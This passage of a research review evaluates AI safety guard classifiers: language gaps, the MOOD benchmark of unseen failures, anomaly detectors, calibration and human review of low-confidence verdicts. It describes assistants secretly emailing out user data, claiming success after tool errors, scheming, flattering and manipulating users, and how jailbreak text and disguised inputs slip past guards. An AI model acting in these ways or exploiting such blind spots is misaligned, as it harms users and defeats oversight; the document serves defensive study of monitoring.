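These averages combine missed harm with false alarms. MultiJail contains only harmful requests, so every error on it is a miss, and the share missed rose from 16.0% to 19.5%. Average confidence fell by 1.5 points, but the published averages don't show whether the new misses were confident. If the new misses accounted for the whole fall, they lost about 43 points each and ended up close to 0.5. If the fall was spread over all the requests, most of the new misses could still have been confident.

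Translation quality also affects the results. Du and colleagues gave the models human and machine translations of the same items from two non-safety benchmarks. Accuracy was higher on the machine-translated version in all 23 comparisons, so safety tests that rely on machine translation may understate the loss.

Confidence thresholds chosen in English were less reliable in Swahili and Tamil. The team set each model's threshold so that 95% of accepted answers in English were correct across all tasks, including those unrelated to safety. At the same thresholds, 90.6% of accepted answers were correct in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil. Restoring 95% in Tamil required a stricter threshold that accepted only 60% of answers, compared with 86% for the same items in English.

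Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested guards that check each action of an AI agent, but recorded only verdicts. They translated the user's request and left the action, the rest of the record and the correct label unchanged. An unfamiliar language can change guards' verdicts in either direction. With requests in Amharic, one nine-billion-parameter guard caught 7.4 percentage points fewer unsafe actions, while a 30-billion-parameter guard flagged 5.0 points more safe ones. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for guards, also mainly measures verdicts, using recall, false-positive rate and F1.

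Harmful requests may be easier for a guard to detect in a low-resource language than in a cipher. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes classifiers that detect harmful requests from a chat model's activations. With Gemma, a classifier trained on high-resource languages and one low-resource language reached an average F1 of 0.91 on other low-resource languages. With Llama, the average was only 0.63, so how well harmful requests can be detected from activations depends heavily on the chat model.

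## Harms outside the training data: the MOOD benchmark

A harmful input can also involve a kind of harm that is new to the guard, such as an assistant secretly emailing out a user's data. This is hard to study with released guards because developers train them on very large safety datasets and often do not disclose the contents. If a released guard catches an unusual failure, an outsider can't tell whether it generalised or was trained on many similar examples.

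Feng, Srivastava and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guards. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), appeared in May 2026. It has a training set of 85,164 conversations and seven test sets, each containing a kind of failure excluded from the training data.

### The seven excluded failures

The prompts in the guards' training data come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. The excluded failures are:

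- **Jailbreaks** (583 conversations): harmful requests in code, in a fictional setting or among irrelevant material.
- **Missing tools** (1,458): the assistant misuses software tools or lies about the results. In one case it announces that it has created a playlist after the tool returned an error.
- **Hidden tool calls** (1,488): the assistant does something extra without telling the user. Asked whether 17 is prime, it first emails out the user's profile and conversation log.
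- **Insecure code** (1,998): the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- **Scheming** (1,006): the assistant writes out a plan to harm the user, then gives advice that sounds friendly.
- **Extreme sycophancy** (2,203): the assistant showers the user with praise, whatever the user has said.
- **Controlling** (1,499): the assistant subtly steers the user towards behaviour that will damage the user.

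To check that these failures were new, the researchers had a language model look for each one in samples of the data. It found the defining property in 93% to 100% of the test conversations. In the guards' training data, it found six of the seven properties in 0.3% to 2.9% of conversations, and the controlling property in 7.8%. The researchers attribute most of the training-data matches to mistakes by the judging model. The test conversations overlap with the training data in length and reading difficulty, so a guard can't identify them from those features alone.

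Some of the jailbreak labels are doubtful. In one published example, an encoded request asks about sabotaging an aircraft, and the assistant replies with a general list of navigation equipment. In another, a customer asks about disputing a card payment and gets sensible advice. A guard that marks either conversation as safe is scored as missing a jailbreak, which lowers its recall, although it has arguably made no mistake.

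### Which failures the guards caught

The researchers fine-tuned six general language models, three from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, to score how unsafe each conversation is as a whole. The table shows each guard's recall in per cent, with the threshold set to flag 1% of the 2,160 familiar safe conversations. The last row is the unweighted average over the seven unfamiliar sets.

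| Test set | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 86.6 | 90.8 | 92.6 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.6 |
| Controlling | 72.0 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 60.8 | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 35.8 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 40.6 | 44.8 | 55.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 27.4 | 46.3 | 49.5 | 12.4 | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Scheming | 14.4 | 37.1 | 42.0 | 35.8 | 19.1 | 24.8 |
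| Hidden tool calls | 0.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average, unfamiliar sets | 21.4 | 31.3 | 32.9 | 21.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |

All six guards caught most of the controlling conversations, which often contain plainly bad advice that resembles the harms in the training data. This set also had the most matches in the audit. More surprisingly, even the best guard missed 58% of the scheming conversations, although the assistant writes its harmful plan in ordinary words.

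None of the guards caught any of the 1,998 insecure-code conversations, whereas flagging conversations at random, at the permitted rate of 1%, would have caught about 20. Detection rates on the two tool sets were also mostly below 1%, so the guards generally flagged these failures less often than they flagged ordinary safe chat.

This is a ranking failure for a filter that must keep false alarms low, but it is measured at only one threshold. No insecure-code conversation scored above the top 1% of safe ones, but all of them could still have scored just above the other 99%. MOOD also has no separate set of safe coding or tool-use conversations for comparison. The guards may fail to distinguish insecure from secure code, or they may give all code low scores while still ranking the insecure examples higher.

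The results also don't show how confident the guards were in their misses, because the team published neither the thresholds nor the scores. If a guard's threshold was an unsafe score of 0.05, it was confident in every miss. If the threshold was 0.9, some of the missed conversations may have scored 0.8, and the guard itself would have labeled them "unsafe".

Larger guards did better on average, but among the Qwen guards, the smallest had the highest recall on scheming. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter guard scored less than two points higher than its 9-billion-parameter guard on the unfamiliar sets, possibly because the team used the same training settings for all sizes and these did not suit the largest.

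### Two measures of unfamiliarity

The researchers then added detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is, whether or not it looks harmful. One of them uses perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For a text of *n* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. The team fine-tuned a separate language model on the safe training conversations only, so its perplexity should rise when a conversation departs from them. LLaDA-Guard can be confident about text that is improbable under both of its labels, whereas perplexity is high for any such text.

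Because perplexity averages over the whole conversation, it can miss a short anomaly. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, each with a log-probability of −1, which gives a perplexity of 2.7. If ten tokens are very surprising, at −8, perplexity rises only to 3.9. If 100 are instead mildly surprising, at −3, it rises to 7.4. The researchers saw this pattern in their data. Flattery runs through much of a sycophantic reply, while a deceptive tool call may involve only a few odd words. In one conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, but few of the tokens are surprising.

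The other detector works on the guard's activations for a conversation, a long list of numbers *h*. The team computed the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these lists over the safe training conversations, then measured how far a new conversation lies from the mean:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance. The inverse covariance matrix rescales each direction by how much the training data varies along it. If safe conversations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated, then moving 10 units in the first direction gives a distance of 1, while moving 5 units in the second gives a distance of 5.

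*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) applied Mahalanobis distance to dialogue systems and found that it worked far better than ordinary straight-line distance. Detectors differ in which examples they measure the distance from. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses both the safe and the unsafe training examples, and treats an input as unfamiliar only if it is far from both. MOOD's detector uses only the safe examples, so it can also treat a harm that appeared in the training data as unfamiliar.

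### Adding the detectors to the guard

Mahalanobis distances in MOOD typically run from 50 to 100, while a guard's logits are much smaller. The team therefore combined the two with a weight λ:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

Here *S*<sub>OOD</sub> is the detector's score or, when both detectors are used, the average of their normalised scores. The researchers used no unfamiliar data to choose λ, taking the largest value that did not reduce recall on familiar harms. They set a new threshold for the combined score so that it still flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

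Suppose λ is 0.1 and two conversations both get a guard logit of −3. One lies at distance 60 and the other at 95, so their combined scores are 3 and 6.5, and a threshold of 5 flags only the second. The table shows the Gemma 9B guard's recall in per cent.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
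| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average, unfamiliar sets | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

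The paper's abstract reports a rise in average recall from 39% to 45%, but these averages include the familiar harms as an eighth set. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, a slightly larger gain, but the guard and detectors together still missed about 61% of the harm.

Recall improved mostly on failures that the guard already caught fairly often. It rose by almost 24 points on jailbreaks, while recall on insecure code and the two tool sets stayed near zero. The benchmark's public page, *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, lists 17.4% instead of 2.7% for missing tools with the Mahalanobis detector. The higher figure puts this combination slightly ahead of the one with both detectors, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

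The gain also depends on the false-alarm rate and the method of extracting activations. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, adding both detectors raised the published average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. About 11 safe conversations determine the threshold at that rate, so the comparison is noisy. For the Mahalanobis detector, the team compared six ways of extracting activations. Using the guard's last token, where the guard makes its classification, added 6 points to the average, while the other five added less than 2. The published comparison uses the test sets, so the reported gain is somewhat optimistic if the researchers chose the extraction method from those results.

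An ensemble of five guards had an average recall of 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard. The ensemble used the highest of the five guards' scores, on the theory that their scores would differ on unfamiliar conversations and at least one would be high enough to flag the harm. But the scores were highly correlated.

### The comparison with a guard 20 times larger

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues report that adding detectors helped more than using a guard with 20 times as many parameters. Their evidence comes from the Qwen models, where the 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors had a published average of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard alone.

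The lead of the small guard with detectors over the large guard comes from scheming conversations. It caught 43.3% of them and the large guard caught 24.8%, but the small guard caught 35.8% even without detectors. The large guard was better on controlling conversations, by 12 points, and on familiar harms, by 4.

The Gemma models give the opposite result. The smallest Gemma guard with both detectors averaged 34.8%, while the largest guard alone, with 13.5 times as many parameters, averaged 40.4%. Detectors do not reliably replace a larger guard, but they look like an improvement that takes little extra compute, since the perplexity detector needs only one extra model of the same size as the guard.

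### False alarms on harmless Swahili

A detector of unfamiliar text should also flag unfamiliar text that is harmless. To test this, the researchers machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the thresholds that gave a 1% false alarm rate on familiar safe conversations.

| Method (Gemma 9B) | Swahili conversations wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0 |
| Guard with perplexity | 10.9 |
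| Guard with Mahalanobis | 98.4 |
| Guard with both | 97.8 |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6 |

The Mahalanobis detector made the filter block nearly everything in Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall on the harmful sets. This is probably because the safe training data hardly varied in the direction that separates Swahili from the rest, so a few examples considerably increase the measured spread in that direction, which shrinks distances along it.

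The team takes this as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the inputs are harmless. But developers would first have to notice each new kind of harmless input, and 7.6% is still well above the intended 1%. MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, and making the language familiar to the detector might also stop it from catching them. That would leave only the guard, which flagged nothing in Swahili.

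Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A detector based on a classifier's activations measures whether those activations are unusual, not whether the input is. A classifier is not trained to represent differences that don't matter for its task. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs, with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The classifier's activations for dogs overlapped with those for cats.

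Their evidence comes from images, but the MOOD results show a similar pattern. In a plot of a Qwen guard's activations, familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay along that line, and the Mahalanobis detector improved recall on them relatively little. Insecure code and the tool failures lay further from the line. Their recall had the largest relative gains but started near zero. For that guard, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%.

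### Training on more kinds of harm

To test whether more varied training data could make the detectors unnecessary, the team trained guards on the original data plus six of the seven unfamiliar sets, and tested each guard on the set left out. For Gemma 9B, recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool calls, but reached only 1.9% on insecure code. Average recall over the seven sets was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% with both detectors.

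Part of that gain comes from similarities between the test sets, especially the two about tools. The researchers tried to separate this effect from any benefit of variety by training guards with one added set each and counting a harmful conversation as caught if any of the six relevant guards flagged it. On most sets, this "union" did about as well as the single guard trained on all six, so they conclude that variety alone does not reliably help.

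However, the comparison favours the union, because each of its guards may flag 1% of safe conversations, or up to 6% together, while the single guard may flag only 1%. The single guard still had a recall of 81.6% on scheming, against 58.4% for the union, which is strong evidence that variety sometimes helps. On jailbreaks it caught 61.2%, fewer than the original guard with both detectors.

### Uneven coverage in released guards

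In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how detection by guards in actual use varies between subject areas. (Their benchmark is separate from PolyGuard-8B, the multilingual guard in TRACE.) They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law, education and code generation. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with safe examples on the same topic. The team tested 19 guards and recorded only their verdicts, partly because several commercial services do not reveal scores.

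Nobody outside the companies knows which of these harms the guards had met in training, so the results show gaps in coverage without showing that novelty caused them. The published recall and F1 also allow an estimate of false alarms. If half the examples are harmful, and *R* is recall, the false-positive rate is

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{2R}{F_1} - 1 - R$$

Each cell in the table shows the percentage of harmful examples flagged, followed by the estimated percentage of safe examples flagged. The estimates are less accurate if the published F1 values are averages over categories.

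| Domain | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard | Granite Guardian 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 70 / 1 | 76 / 6 | 86 / 29 | 90 / 22 |
| Social media messaging | 49 / 12 | 55 / 22 | 85 / 39 | 82 / 48 |
| Finance | 49 / 49 | 61 / 47 | 77 / 1 | 86 / 4 |
| Law | 49 / 73 | 66 / 67 | 64 / 3 | 74 / 11 |
| Education | 19 / 14 | 23 / 15 | 65 / 23 | 84 / 27 |
| Data protection (GDPR) | 25 / 25 | 3 / 10 | 90 / 81 | 88 / 37 |
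| Code generation | 8 / 1 | 29 / 20 | 50 / 33 | 55 / 17 |

Llama Guard 3 flagged 70% of harmful cybersecurity examples and 8% of harmful code-generation examples, with few false alarms in either domain. It flagged harmful and safe examples equally often in finance, and apparently flagged safe examples more often in law. This could happen if the guard treats legal or financial advice as risky in itself. WildGuard separated harmful from safe examples well in finance and law, but hardly at all in the GDPR domain, which covers the EU's data-protection law. The safe examples were designed to resemble the harmful ones, so the guards would probably be better at telling harmful examples from ordinary benign text.

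Code generation was the hardest domain for several guards. Aegis Defensive had the highest recall of the 19 guards in this domain, at 56.1%, whereas the best guards had over 90% recall in the cybersecurity domain. This fits MOOD's result on insecure code, although Poly-Guard's code examples also cover other problems, such as biased programs.

Kang, Chen and colleagues also conclude that smaller guards can outperform larger ones, citing Llama Guard 3, whose smaller version had a higher average F1 than the larger one (48.5% against 42.3%). But the smaller model's recall and F1 were close to what random flagging would produce in every domain. Flagging half of a balanced set at random gives an F1 of 50%. The larger model had a lower F1 mainly because it flagged fewer inputs.

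Jailbreak text made the gaps worse. The team took harmful examples that the five best guards had all caught and appended text optimised to evade the guards. Granite Guardian 5B then missed 93% of the examples, and three of the others missed 65% to 78%. WildGuard missed 20% overall, ranging from less than 4% in finance and law to 36% under the GDPR.

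## Whether low confidence points to the missed harms

An operator can tolerate a guard that misses harmful prompts if a person checks those prompts before they do damage. One common arrangement lets the guard decide when its confidence is high and sends the remaining cases to human reviewers. This helps only if wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than right ones. They do on ordinary benchmarks, and several studies from 2026 measured the difference. Far less evidence exists for disguised or unfamiliar inputs.

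### Reviewing the least confident half

Hu ranked each model's verdicts by confidence, set aside the least confident ones as if for human review, and computed the error rate on the rest. If the model still decides a share *c* of the items, and *R*(*c*) is its error rate on them, then the share of all its errors that reviewers never see is

$$\frac{c\,R(c)}{R(1)}$$

Reviewing a random half of the items would leave the error rate unchanged and catch half the errors. The table shows the results of selecting items by confidence instead. The last column is the share of all errors in the less confident half.

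| Model | Error, all items (%) | Error, most confident 80% (%) | Error, most confident half (%) | Errors caught by reviewing the other half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 84 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3 | 12.6 | 8.4 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5 | 13.7 | 8.4 | 80 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5 | 20.9 | 12.0 | 76 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2 | 29.0 | 24.7 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4 | 43.3 | 33.2 | 64 |
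| Average | 25.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 | 74 |

When half of all traffic was reviewed, selecting by confidence beat random selection for every model, and the average error fell from 26% to 15%. Most operators could not review that much, and reviewing a fifth lowered the average error only to 21%. The models were all general models instructed to moderate, not dedicated guards.

The gain remained when Hu ranked items within each benchmark and reviewed half of each, so it does not come from setting aside whole benchmarks that the models found hard. The average error on the rest was 13.9%, slightly lower than with a single ranking across benchmarks. OLMo's error fell from 24.7% to 19.3%, so its confidence was less comparable between benchmarks. The likely reason is BeaverTails, where OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items. Its accuracy there was about 50% and its ECE was 44.6%, so its average confidence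 was near 0.94 if it was overconfident throughout. Many of those misses, none of which involved disguised content, would then rank above correct verdicts on other benchmarks.

The published rates also limit how many of OLMo's missed harms reviewers could find. OLMo missed about 378 of some 700 harmful items and wrongly flagged about 69 benign ones. The more confident half of its answers contained about 173 errors. At most 69 of those can be false alarms, so about 104 to 173 are missed harms. Reviewers who read only the less confident half would therefore miss between 27% and 46% of the harms that OLMo missed.

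Some of the errors that review catches may be disputes about labels, like many of the apparent misses in *GLiGuard*. Hu had two language models relabel 150 of the items. On the 25 from Aegis, their labels agreed closely with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91) but much less with the benchmark's own (0.68 and 0.61). Low confidence is reasonable on items with disputed labels, and a reviewer might well decide that the guard was right. A bomb recipe in a cipher isn't ambiguous in this way once decoded, so the benchmarks may overstate how well review would work on disguised requests.

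### Splitting ECE by true class

Hu also computed class-conditional ECE, which is ECE measured separately on the harmful and benign items. It helps explain how OLMo had both the lowest overall ECE and the most misses. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items | Harmful items missed | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
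| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7 | 31.0 | 6.3 | 54.1 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8 | 7.3 | 26.4 | 7.5 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 25.0 | 13.9 | 26.1 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.7 | 8.5 | 32.2 | 10.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 3.0 | 73.0 | 7.7 | 84.8 |

For four of the models, the overall ECE is close to the average of the two class figures. For OLMo, that average is 18.7%, but the published ECE is 12.7%, which suggests that errors in opposite directions cancelled out. OLMo was right on 90% of benign items, apparently with an average confidence of about 0.84, so it was underconfident by 6 points. It was right on only 46% of harmful items, with an average confidence of about 0.77, so it was overconfident by 31 points. These gaps partly offset each other when benign and harmful items fall in the same confidence group, and half the difference between them is 12.5 points, almost exactly the published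 figure. OLMo would drop behind Gemma if the models were ranked by the average of the two class figures.

Llama's results show that a low ECE on harmful items isn't enough either. The model flagged most of the harmful items and most of the benign ones, so its confident "unsafe" verdicts were nearly always right on harmful text and nearly always wrong on benign text.

The split also limits how often OLMo can have been confidently wrong. Among harmful items that it labelled with confidence above 0.9, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at least the share of misses minus 0.1. Since the ECE on harmful items is 31%, confident misses can make up at most 41% of those items. OLMo missed 54%, so at least about a quarter of its misses had a confidence of 0.9 or less. This calculation would not work with the overall ECE, because the benign items hide part of the gap.

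A perfectly calibrated guard can still have a high class-conditional ECE. Suppose a guard gives 100 prompts an unsafe score of 0.2, and 20 of them are harmful. It labels all 100 "safe" with confidence 0.8 and is right 80 times, so its overall ECE is 0. On the 20 harmful prompts it is always wrong, so its ECE is 80%. Class-conditional ECE on harmful prompts is better read as a measure of the guard's confidence in its wrong answers. Computing it requires the true labels, so an operator can do so on a test set but not on live traffic.

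A better-calibrated confidence score can be less useful for review. Hu asked the general models to state their confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 and compared this with the confidence from token probabilities. For all six models, the stated confidence had a lower ECE but was worse at separating wrong verdicts from right ones.

### Dedicated guards and adversarial prompts

For the four dedicated guards, Hu published the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) but not the error rates after review. The AURC is the average of *R*(*c*) as *c* goes from a tiny share of items to all of them. If items were chosen for review at random, it would equal the overall error rate. When half the items are harmful, that rate is the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate.

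| System | Harmful items missed (%) | Benign items flagged (%) | Overall error (%) | AURC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 10.9 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Aegis | 16.7 | 18.7 | 17.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5 | 4.8 | 19.7 | 9.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2 | 3.8 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| General models, mean | 18.2 | 32.9 | 25.6 | 14.0 |

The guards' confidence was also informative. AURC was 53% lower than under random review for Aegis and 36% lower for ShieldGemma, with the other two guards in between. Hu writes that several guards miss more harm outside their documented coverage, but these miss rates are averages over six benchmarks and mix covered and uncovered harms. The clearest example is ShieldGemma, which missed most of the harms in BeaverTails. Its confidence was also the least useful of the four, perhaps because its policy leaves out many of the harms it missed.

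Safety-Flag's closest thing to a jailbreak test is its set of WildGuard items. Hu reports separate results on this set only for the six general models. Five of them missed a larger share of harmful items on it than on average across the seven benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B missed 21%, its highest rate on any benchmark, compared with 8% on average. But the six models' average ECE was 18.9% on the WildGuard items and 20.7% across all seven benchmarks, so there is no sign that their confidence became less reliable overall. This evidence is thin because the set also contains ordinary prompts and Hu reports neither class-conditional ECE nor the effect of review on this set.

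### ResponseGuard and a guard without intermediate scores

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a larger gain from review. ResponseGuard, a two-billion-parameter classifier, reads a request, the assistant's response and any accompanying image, and outputs the probability that the response is harmful. Its ECE was 4.3%. The error rate was 17.2% on all cases and 5.5% after Na set aside the least confident half, so that half contained about 84% of the errors.

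The error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% on text and from 20.1% to 8.4% on images. ResponseGuard made more mistakes on images and was less confident there, averaging 0.835 compared with 0.895 on text. If Na ranked all the cases together, reviewers would therefore get a larger share of the image cases, roughly 59% compared with 44% of the text cases, based on the published error rates. Na does not say how many of the remaining errors are missed harms and how many are false alarms.

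Na compares ResponseGuard with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Na calls the reasoning guard's scores "almost perfectly polarized", with an unsafe score of zero or one in 99.8% of cases. Nearly all its verdicts are therefore tied in confidence, which makes it impossible to select the least confident half. A plausible cause is that the written reasoning settles the answer before the guard reaches the verdict word, so the probability of that word reflects only whether it fits the reasoning.

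Having the guard reason about each case several times and checking whether its verdicts agree might reveal some of its uncertainty. Na did this to study whether the reasoning matters, and two runs disagreed on only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. The guard's F1 on text responses was 78.8%, which suggests that it made many more errors than there were disagreements. Most of its mistakes would therefore recur in every run, and reviewing the disagreements would miss them.

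Neither result comes from an adversarial test of confidence. The test suite includes responses from HarmBench and WildGuard, on which ResponseGuard reached F1 scores of 83.4% and 75.4%, but Na gives no separate calibration or review results for them. ResponseGuard's training data and test suite were both released with GuardReasoner-VL, so the test provides little evidence about kinds of harm absent from its training data.

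### A second model that checks the guard

A separate model can also estimate how likely a guard's verdict is to be correct. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which moderation verdicts are wrong and used its predictions to choose cases for human review. Its inputs include the moderator's token probabilities and stated confidence, so it may miss errors that the moderator makes with high confidence.

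*CorrectGuard*, by Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman of Microsoft, doesn't use the guard's scores at all. It is meant for operators whose privacy rules forbid people to read user inputs and whose guard returns only verdicts. A separate model, the checker, receives the input and the guard's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. The team built each checker from 12 of 13 public datasets and tested it on the one left out. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and benign text.

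The most accurate checkers were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 prompted with an instruction and ten worked examples, an approach known as in-context learning. The table gives ranges because the team tried three ways of writing the instruction and choosing the examples.

| Guard | Guard's accuracy (%) | Checker's accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Wrong verdicts found (%) | Datasets with a gain, of 13 |
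|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58 | 81.9 to 84.0 | 23.7 to 25.8 | 70 to 73 | 10 to 11 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 69 | 81.1 to 82.7 | 12.1 to 13.6 | 62 to 67 | 9 to 10 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68 | 76.1 to 78.9 | 8.5 to 11.2 | 57 to 62 | 6 to 8 |

These gains are measured against a checker that accepts every verdict, so its accuracy equals the guard's own. A gain of 25.8 points means that the accuracy of predicting whether Granite Guardian was right rose from 58% to 84%. The paper's text gives a range of 10.1 to 25.8 points, but its results also include a gain of 8.5 points.

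With only two labels, reversing a wrong verdict makes it right, so an operator who reversed every verdict the checker rejected would get exactly the checker's accuracy. GPT-5.4 may have learned something about the guards' mistakes, or it may simply have judged the inputs better than they did. Having GPT-5.4 label the inputs directly would distinguish these explanations, but the team did not run that comparison. The gains were largest for the least accurate guard, which fits the simpler explanation that GPT-5.4 judged the inputs better.

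Even so, this is the most direct evidence that an outside check can find missed harm. The three guards missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged only 6% to 10% of benign ones, so most of their wrong verdicts were probably misses. The checker's prompt contained no examples from the datasets left out, but GPT-5.4 may have seen them in training if its training data included public benchmarks. There are no separate figures for the one dataset made up of jailbreaks. For Qwen3Guard, two of the three versions beat the baseline on fewer than half the datasets.

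GPT-5.4 returned verdicts without scores, so the team used smaller checkers to study ranking. The best, a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-4, ranked right verdicts above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on datasets left out of training was above 20% for all three guards. Its scores can therefore help decide what to review first, but they are not accurate probabilities that a verdict is right.

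With the same ranking and the best small checker for each guard, the operator could accept only 24% to 36% of verdicts without review while keeping the error rate among them at or below 10%. With a 15% limit, the share was 38% to 52%. The study chose these cut-offs knowing which verdicts were wrong, which an operator would not know for new traffic. It never compares the checkers with the guards' own confidence, so it does not show whether an operator who can see that confidence would need a checker.

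### Errors caused by an attack

Ordinary errors often have low confidence because the text contains evidence for both labels. Disguising a harmful request can instead remove the evidence of harm and move the score past the uncertain middle to where benign prompts usually score. A reviewer who checks only low-confidence prompts would see a request whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.45, but would miss one that falls to 0.02.

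*One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) measured confidence in models that approve or block the actions of AI agents. Across 1,410 decisions that an attack reversed, the average margin, meaning the gap in probability between the competing options, was 0.149 before the attack and 0.151 after it. The models were about as confident in the wrong answer as they had been in the right one, but not very confident in either, since with two options a margin of 0.15 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.58.

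Low confidence was a poor guide to the missed harms. Under attack, 60% of the cases that should have been blocked got through. Sending the least confident 10% of traffic to reviewers reduced this to 54%, as reviewing a random 10% would have. Reviewing the least confident 46% reduced it to 25%, compared with about 32% for random review and zero for a perfect choice of cases. Low confidence doesn't help find the failures if many other decisions have equally low confidence.

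Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, found a more favourable case with Jev, the commercial classifier that Mishra and colleagues also tested. They added a sentence that asked only why someone might make the harmful request. Of the 79 requests Jev had flagged, 19 then got a milder verdict, and 7 of those passed completely, all with low confidence. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to reviewers would have caught all 7. Seven cases can't rule out confident misses, because even if a third of such passes were confident, a sample of seven would contain none about 6% of the time. The team also notes that passing these messages isn't necessarily a mistake, since the added sentence changes what the user is asking for.

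A low-confidence review that catches missed harms in ordinary data will therefore catch missed jailbreaks only when the disguise leaves the score in the range that reviewers check. WildGuard's frequent low confidence on jailbroken HarmBench prompts is somewhat encouraging, but it is unknown whether those prompts included the ones it missed. WildGuard also labeled a blank prompt "safe" with near certainty, which suggests that the review could miss harmful text the model cannot interpret. No published study has measured what share of a dedicated guard's missed jailbreaks a low-confidence review would catch.

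Operators have reason to check some confident verdicts as well as unconfident ones. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) recommends that people check at least 10% of an automated judge's verdicts in safety tests of small models, sampled across levels of confidence. In that study, a jailbreak classifier judged replies from 12 models. Its average confidence on each model's replies was only weakly correlated with how well its verdicts agreed with a recheck (0.31, not statistically significant). With only 12 averages, this is weak evidence, and it does not show whether confidence separates good verdicts from bad ones on a single model's replies.

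Random checks can put an upper limit on the rate of confident misses, but they rarely find any when harmful messages are scarce. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen messages that the guard confidently passed and find nothing harmful, they can be about 95% sure that fewer than 1% of such messages are harmful. If the guard confidently passes a million messages a day, almost 10,000 of them could still be harmful. Detectors of unfamiliar input could direct reviewers to messages that are more likely to be harmful, but would also raise false alarms like those MOOD recorded on harmless Swahili.

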